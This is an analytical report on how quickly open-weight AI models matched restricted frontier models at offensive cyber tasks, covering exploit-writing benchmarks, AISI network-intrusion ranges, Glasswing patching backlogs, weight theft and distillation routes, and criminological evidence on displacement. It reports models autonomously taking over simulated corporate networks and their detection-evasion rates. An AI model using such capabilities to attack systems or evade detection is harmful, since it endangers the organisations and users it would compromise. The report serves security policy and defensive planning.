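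All these measurements are based on the age of the closed models that open models have already matched, so closed models that no open model has matched don't affect the result. GLM-5.2 was four months behind because it equalled a model from February, and it would still have been four months behind if Mythos Preview had been twice as good. AISI therefore warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

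### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable on some benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models at hacking.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine and asks it to write exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, so a model can score 32 per cent without finishing one. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running the attacker's own code, while the best American models reached it on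 an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

It did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the most capable closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

Whether Kimi K3 had caught up with Mythos Preview therefore depends on the standard. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3, from an open-weight developer, did the same within about 100 days. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is far from reliable, and it still couldn't write a full browser exploit.

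The two institutes call their results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the comparison shows what the models can do and overstates what a member of the public could get from them.

### Was Mythos Preview really ahead?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members.

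On the old trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a rough forecast of March to June 2027 for open models. With the confidence interval included, the range is November 2026 to December 2027.

That forecast applies to writing exploits. Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is much less certain. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, attackers already had much of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

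But AISLE showed those models the relevant code. An attacker has to find that code first, usually in a program with thousands of functions (separate blocks of code). Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags 90 per cent of the flawed functions and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The model would look excellent if tested only on the ten flawed functions, because it would find nine, but on the whole program it would also raise about 500 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce that to about ten.

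Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from its ability to write exploits. Partners reported few false alarms, probably because a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch accepts that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that much of the surge in reported flaws in April and May could have come from companies suddenly spending money on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

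Sivesind (2026) reports a similar claim about GLM-5.2 in *Alert*. Testers found that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted searches for vulnerabilities, where the tester has already partly narrowed the search. This is compatible with GLM-5.2's failure to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench, because the two tests measure different skills.

AISLE's result weakens the case for withholding flaw-finding ability from the public, particularly since defenders can run many cheap models in parallel on their own code. It doesn't show that anybody had matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

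### GLM-5.3

Z.ai came close to the same capability within a few months. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of others.

The main result, reported by Kumari, is that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. These counts don't fit well with the earlier joint test, in which the best American models fully exploited about half the vulnerabilities. The American models in that test may have been newer, and the testers may have set up the benchmark differently, so it's safer to compare GLM-5.3 only with the models that Anthropic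 tested alongside it.

Anthropic's own test of harder exploits gives weaker evidence. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 tasks, Mythos on 6 per cent, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on none (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were equally good and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would get all four by luck about one time in 16. Still, the result suggests that GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, was ahead of the other Chinese developers. Their lag hardly matters to defenders, because anyone can download the best open-weight model.

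Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has asked US senators to act against distillation, so it stands to gain if Chinese open models look dangerous. But it also had reason to want its own lead to look longer, and CAISI separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The bigger limitation is that these benchmarks measure exploit writing, not whether GLM-5.3 can carry out a long attack on a network as well as Mythos Preview can.

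Another closed model matched Mythos Preview at exploit writing in less than five months, far sooner than the calculation from the old trend suggested. An open model that matches Mythos Preview at everything it does may have taken longer.

### Four routes to the same capability

Another developer can build an equivalent model independently, and Kapoor's reasons mostly concern this route. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 shows how little this may take for a company that already has a good model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks. If this is true, Z.ai needed no new base model to go from no complete exploits on ExploitBench to one in every eight attempts, and the two releases were about two months apart. GLM-5.2's weights were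 already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have started from the same point.

The second route is to train on another model's outputs. Axios reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an unlawful distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason that Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible, because a public model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from.

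Restriction should therefore slow distillation more than it slows independent work. In April, only Anthropic and Glasswing's members could see Mythos Preview's outputs. GLM-5.3 still matched it on ExploitBench, which suggests Z.ai didn't need those outputs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was on public sale for part of the summer.

The third route is theft of the weights, which could end exclusivity overnight. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the stolen model to itself, so the original developer would lose its monopoly but most criminals would be no better off. If the thief published the weights, the preparation window would close for everyone. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted them on an internet forum within about a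 week. Anthropic and OpenAI give their vetted users access through a hosted service, so those users have no copy of the weights to leak.

The last route is unauthorised access, in which an outsider uses a restricted model through somebody who is allowed to use it. The risk grows with the number of users. If each member organisation has a one in 1,000 chance each month of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach in six months is 26 per cent with 50 members and 70 per cent with 200. The probability per member is invented, but the increase would be steep with any small figure. Such a breach does less damage than theft because the outsider doesn't get a copy of the model.

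| Route | What the newcomer gets | What has to happen first | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | A model of its own | Funding, chips and training | Nothing |
| Training on another model's outputs | Some of the other model's skills | Access to enough useful outputs, then training | Block further access; the trained model remains |
| Theft of weights | The complete model | A successful theft | Very little |
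| Unauthorised access | Use of the hosted model | A failure by someone with access | End the access and examine the records |

### Followers who hold back

A developer that catches up may choose to withhold some of its capabilities. Moonshot did this to some extent with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in autumn 2026 and planned to publish as an open-weight model by 4 November. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises it used to improve the model, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently checked the result.

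The filtered version failed twice as often, on 19 per cent of the test instead of 9.5, but K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Moonshot therefore gave up less capability than it had gained between the two models, so its open models kept improving, but more slowly. Filtering is also inherently limited in a model that writes code well, because much of what an attacker needs to know about software is ordinary programming.

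Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This is a modest aim for a company behind the frontier. If "absolute" includes closed models, Moonshot could release a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra and still meet that aim.

China's government may impose stricter limits. The week before Moonshot's announcement, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. It was still open for public comment. Its effect on the lag would depend on whether officials treat a general coding model as a vulnerability-finding tool and treat publishing its weights as an export.

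A government rule could matter more than any one company's restraint. If five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is only 33 per cent. Leahy chose not to release his replication of GPT-2, but Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs. A Chinese law could bind Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek at once, though it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

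### Zero Energy

The leading American models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest range so far, a network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in all 12 runs. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no route planted by its designers, so a model has to find its own.

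AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes separate systems for the offices, the administrators and the research department, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain a form of the research administrator's password, and AISI told them the goal but gave them no hints.

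GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the September model, and cost 61 per cent less. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Besides having no security staff and a configuration error, the network lacked some protections that a real one might have. AISI had switched off a set of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September or later. But Haigh thinks the network may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

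A separate test shows that a model can get much better at breaking into systems without getting better at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success at evading detection was 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, and that it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones.

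If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh, using a slightly shorter lag, expects this sometime during 2027. The wider period seems wise because in July the best result by an open-weight developer's model was a single completion of the much easier range, and a jump as large as Astra's could take longer to match than the usual lag implies. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no direct measure yet of how far behind other developers are. It expects to test their models later.

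### How the forecasts have done

Several organisations had predicted how fast all this would happen.

| Forecast | Period it implies | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham of Anthropic, April: other companies match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Z.ai matched it at writing exploits in August |
| IAPS: adversaries reach its level by November 2026 or sooner | Up to November 2026 | Correct for exploit writing |
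| Anthropic, June: many other developers have models of this class in six to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | The first open-weight one came in August; "many" is undecided |
| AISI: no model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | To the end of 2026 | Wrong; GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it |

Events moved faster than the two Anthropic forecasts and AISI's forecast predicted. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept revising its forecasts upwards during the year. IAPS made the most accurate forecast by projecting the existing lag forward.

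In June, Anthropic predicted that many developers would reach this level by June 2027. Public evidence doesn't yet show that many have. OpenAI has clearly reached it, and Z.ai has reached it at writing exploits. Moonshot's claims for K3.1 Pro rest on its own test, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task on Anthropic's harder test. The forecast could still prove right, because its period has only just begun.

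However, the length of the delay depends on when the first open-weight model with the capability is released, and Anthropic was too optimistic about that date. Its forecast implied that defenders would have eight to 14 months from the launch of Glasswing in April. For exploit writing, they had less than five. A defender who relied on the forecast and planned to finish repairs by December would have been about three months late.

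Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's observation on 6 October that, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is mild evidence that releasing a capable open model doesn't cause an immediate wave of attacks, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Until there is better evidence, defenders who learn of a new restricted model should plan for others to have something similar in about four or five months, and shouldn't count on having longer.

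## Is the time used?

The time to prepare for AI exploit writing began with Mythos Preview in April and ended in late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. At about that time, Anthropic had counted 26,153 suspected flaws and 421 patches from its own search of open-source software. The small number of patches doesn't show that the time was wasted, because the count leaves out companies that repaired their own products, and many of the suspected flaws were trivial, duplicates or mistakes.

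### From a suspected flaw to a patch

A model's finding starts as a candidate, which may be a crash or only a guess that some code is unsafe. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. The finder then reports it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix and publish a new version. Other products often contain copies of open-source code, so their makers have to adopt the fix too. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that a count of flaws doesn't measure safety, because most of the work comes between finding a flaw and shipping the fix.

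By convention, people who find software vulnerabilities keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to update. Outsiders therefore can't check most claims about a preparation window until much of it has passed.

Anthropic published the first results from Project Glasswing on 22 May, about six weeks after its launch. It reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe.

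Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 severe. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws and 62.4 per cent to be both real and severe. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 severe flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

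Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the 90-day period remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The company also said a severe flaw took two weeks on average to patch. This is quick, but the average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and 455 of the 530 were still waiting for a patch.

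In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. The 90-day convention is a good reason for the secrecy, but it explains less of the low patch count as time passes. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports of all severities, according to a flowchart reproduced by The Decoder, and by late August all of them were more than 90 days old. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all of those came from the first 1,596 reports, 61 per cent of the reports had not led to a known patch. Many of these unpatched reports probably didn't need a patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without an outside check.

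### Where the work piles up

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. The last column gives the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two dates.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
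| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At this rate, the outside firms would need just over three years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing new. Maintainers would need nearly four years to patch everything already reported to them, though much of it won't need a patch.

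Work also piles up between checking and reporting. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms judged real, Anthropic had reported 1,862. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many others. Meanwhile, somebody else may find those flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that an AI tool had found. The developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

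In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. This avoids the shortage of reviewers by leaving the review to the maintainers, but it can still save time if the reports are good. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation says that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done", because an engineer can verify it at once. Penetration testers checked 97 severe findings from an early version and found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

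The curl project fared worse. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes receiving 45 vulnerability reports in one email on 5 November. His team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, three described things that weren't bugs at all, and in the last, the model's recommended change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. This is compatible with the penetration testers' result, since they looked only at severe findings and Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. But the maintainers still had to read all 45 reports, which Stenberg found too long. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

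Funding for maintainers helps a little. The Atlantic Council cites $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others announced in March to help maintainers sort and repair flaws. If an experienced engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 83 years of work, or about six weeks for each of the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports.

Better instructions to the model can also reduce the work. The Apache Software Foundation used threat models, which describe what a program is supposed to defend against and what it can safely trust. Its security team reviewed each one before any scan. Scans then cost about a fifth less, and maintainers could ignore findings about attacks their software was never meant to resist.

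### Disputes over Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Anthropic publishes the details after the disclosure period, and anyone can then check them against the hash.

The most persistent critic of these records is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and so benefits if customers distrust free data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared the ledger with the dashboard in September. Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 fixes. By November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few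 Fixes* (2026), he could find 217 marked as fixed, while the dashboard's count had risen to 629.

The ledger may lag because Anthropic doesn't identify a flaw there until the flaw's disclosure period has ended. Garrity instead suspects careless, partly automated bookkeeping. Either way, the larger figure depends more on Anthropic's word.

He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real, because by November the ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries out of 7,349. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the discrepancy: the percentage includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so some findings counted as real give nobody anything to repair. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Echo, another security vendor, also raises the possibility that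 the firms received the most promising candidates. If so, the remaining candidates will contain more mistakes.

The dispute over severity matters more, because maintainers use severity to decide what to work on first. In September, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings for the flaws where this was possible. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way. One reason for the gap is that a model reading the code may not know how people use it. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

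The outside firms agreed with Claude more often, giving exactly the same grade to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings on the ledger. But of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, they kept that rating for only 170. A maintainer who handled the reports in Claude's order would still have spent a good deal of time on less serious flaws.

At the September rate of 421 patches in about five months, maintainers would make about 1,000 patches a year, or 4 per cent of the 26,153 findings. The later figures give about 1,100 patches a year, or 3 per cent of 37,966 findings. Maintainers haven't slowed down, but the percentage fell because the models kept finding more.

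A fairer denominator would be the number of flaws that needed repair, which nobody knows. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, and that share still understates the repair rate if many of the unchecked reports resemble curl's. Counting unannounced fixes that Anthropic missed would raise it further. On the other hand, some patches were for minor flaws, and a patch in the original project doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it.

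### Owners who repair their own code

The dashboard's biggest omission is the partners' own software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 before releasing that version, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Because Firefox is its own software, Mozilla didn't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to accept a report.

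Who owns the code seems to affect patching speed at least as much as which model is used. Anthropic says companies using its Claude Security tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source programme. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on sale to the public. Anthropic also attributes the speed to the companies fixing their own code, but it doesn't say how serious the flaws were.

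Microsoft, another Glasswing partner, had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. It credits AI for the increase, though it isn't clear how much of that was Mythos. Hackaday puts September's release at nearly 1,000 fixes and October's at more than 1,400, and November's had nearly 1,100. Microsoft therefore released about two thirds of the year's fixes after GLM-5.3's weights were public. Those fixes still protect customers against later attacks, but they came after the head start that Anthropic gave its partners in April had ended.

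### Installing the patches

Companies have good reason to test a patch before they install it. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes how, after Microsoft's April update, servers that check logins for a whole company network could get stuck restarting. An administrator who had installed the update immediately might have locked everyone out.

Waiting has become more dangerous, though. Google reported in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). That month, attackers were exploiting an OpenSSH flaw within about a week after it became widely known. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

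Some fixes are also hard to install everywhere. To fix Java4Shell, a flaw from November in the software that runs Java programs, owners have to replace that software everywhere, including the copies bundled inside applications. Hackaday notes that the usual scanners for outdated components won't detect the flaw. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers get fixes sooner but have to test them themselves.

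Some patches are more urgent than others. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the standard public catalogue in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. An operator who quickly patches the flaws on that list may be safer than one who works through thousands of others in order. But CISA can list a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so the list cannot protect the first victims.

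### Biological defences take longer

A software flaw exists before anyone attacks it, so a defender with a good model can use a preparation window to find and remove it. Scientists can use the window to improve methods for making vaccines, but they can't make and test a vaccine against a new pathogen before it evolves or someone makes it.

Covid-19 shows how long the later steps take even when governments spend heavily. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial on 2 December, nearly 11 months later. It took that long even though researchers had already spent years working on related viruses and the vaccine technology. Manufacturers and health services then needed much of 2021 to vaccinate most adults in rich countries. A window of four or five months would have covered less than half the time from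 sequence to authorisation.

Protective equipment doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen, so governments can buy it beforehand. Suppose a country wants one reusable respirator for each of 10 million essential workers, and its factories can make 500,000 a month. Making them all would take 20 months. After five months the country would have a quarter of them, which would still protect 2.5 million people and might keep hospitals and power stations running.

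Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest thing in biology to a software patch. A supplier could install screening software within weeks, but a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that hasn't. An industry group has screened its members' orders since 2009. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and didn't revise it until 2023. Most of that time went into agreeing on rules and getting companies to follow them, and restricting an AI model doesn't speed up either unless governments act because they fear what comes next.

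For biology, a delay of a few months mainly helps finish work that has already begun. A government that starts preparing only when a developer restricts a dangerous model will have little ready when other developers catch up.

### Restriction or publicity?

The announcement of Mythos Preview alone could have prompted companies to search their own code with models already on sale, and Anthropic says that Glasswing did prompt many organisations to do this.

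Public models could find at least some of the flaws that Mythos found. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* cites a paper in which models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered, under controlled conditions, vulnerabilities attributed to Mythos. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, curl had fixed 200 to 300 bugs with other AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found the 45 flaws reported to curl in November.

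Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests the opposite, although its engineers may have searched harder the second time. The models differed more clearly in writing exploits. In a test that Anthropic designed and ran with some of Firefox's defences removed, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the browser into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in two.

None of this isolates the effect of restricting access. Restriction made a difference only for repairs that would have come too late if attackers had also had Mythos Preview from April.

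The number of attacks is also inconclusive. On a podcast by Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing year on year in the first half of 2026, even though many more vulnerabilities were being recorded. He took this as a sign of hype. A supporter of restriction could reply that we should expect few attacks while attackers lack the model.

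Comparing organisations would help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of access. About 150 organisations joined Glasswing in June, while similar ones remained outside it. Both groups had read the same news and could buy the same public models. If the new members' repairs rose sharply after June and the others' didn't, access to Mythos Preview probably made the difference. This would show that the model helped defenders, but not that withholding it from everyone else helped them.

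To test the effect of restriction itself, researchers need three facts about each flaw: whether Mythos Preview could exploit it, whether any public model could do so in April, and when most owners installed the fix. They could establish the first two by running the models on the code as it stood in April. Suppose Mythos Preview could exploit 1,000 flaws, public models could exploit 300 of those, and owners had installed fixes for 40 per cent of the other 700 by late August. Researchers could then credit restriction with at most 280 repairs, and fewer if attackers would have overlooked some of those flaws. Installation dates are the hardest to get, but companies whose software updates automatically over the internet could publish them.

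## What do misusers do when access is restricted or watched?

Someone who can't get help from one model may give up, wait or try another. How much harm restriction prevents depends on how many people do each, and on how much damage those who switch can still cause. Nobody has published such figures for AI. The best figures come from studies of what happened after older attempts to block a crime.

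### Crimes that moved and crimes that stopped

When offenders respond to a security measure by switching to another place, method or target, criminologists call it displacement. Displacement is the standard objection to situational crime prevention, the approach behind the theory of friction. In the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, crime also falls where nobody added protection, for instance because offenders don't know how far the new measures reach.

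According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers collected more than 200 evaluations of such measures for a 2009 review. Of these, 102 included some check for displacement or diffusion, with 574 checks in total, and two reviewers coded each check independently. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion in 27 per cent. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

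The Center asks readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. The reviewers counted a result as displacement if it was "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than showing that the same offenders had moved. Researchers who check only neighbouring streets will also miss offenders who move across town. The 26 per cent is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that 26 per cent of the crimes moved. In a later review of police operations in small areas, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues similarly concluded that displacement was far from inevitable and that diffusion seemed more likely.

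These reviews are good evidence against the claim that offenders always find another way. But a burglar who changes neighbourhood has to travel, learn the streets and perhaps find a new buyer, while someone Claude refuses can open another chatbot in a new browser tab. So displacement should be more common among AI users than among burglars, and online crime is a better guide to how common it is.

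### Attacks for $10 a month

Sites called booters are probably the closest older parallel to a chatbot that does a beginner's hacking. They carry out denial-of-service attacks for anyone who pays, typically $10 to $20 a month, flooding a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The customers need no skill, and many sites offer much the same product.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Decoy computers had recorded one common type of attack for five years, and since November 2017 the researchers had also collected the running totals that booters display on their sites. They fitted a statistical model to the decoys' weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the upward trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction.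 Five such periods matched known events.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted | Attacks avoided, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hackers' forum, closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
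| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column shows the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration. The forum closure and the FBI operation each reduced attacks by about 30 per cent, and both effects faded within about three months. Collier and colleagues put little weight on the court cases because their effects varied between countries. Other events in October 2018 may explain part of that month's fall.

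When a booter closed, its customers could move to another. After the FBI operation shut two of the three leading booters, the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The Webstresser takedown caused attacks on the Netherlands to more than double, apparently in revenge on the Dutch police.

Closing the HackForums section worked for longer because it made every booter harder to find. A developer that restricts only its own model is in roughly the same position as the police who took down Webstresser, because users can switch to another service. Matching the effect of the HackForums closure would require most of the popular AI services to become harder to misuse at about the same time.

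Small obstacles had some effect too. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that when the booter vDOS lost the use of PayPal, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Most of them wouldn't learn a new way to pay in order to keep using the same service, but they may have gone to a different booter, so the figure doesn't show that 89 per cent gave up attacking people.

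In a milder intervention, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts from December 2017 to June 2018 telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets grew slightly faster than before. The researchers think the adverts deterred new customers. AI developers could show similar warnings, but I expect they would have less effect, because many booter customers believed they were doing nothing illegal, and someone breaking into a company is less likely to believe that.

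A larger police operation followed in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) reports that police seized around 60 domains, and describes the result as fast recovery but lasting disruption. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that reopened sites had lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors. The first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks, and the second had little effect.

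### Suppliers who come back

Controls on chips or model weights resemble cutting off a drug's ingredients more than arresting its dealers. In 1995, US authorities shut down two companies that had supplied more than half the ingredients for the country's illegal methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price was back to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were close to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime hardly changed.

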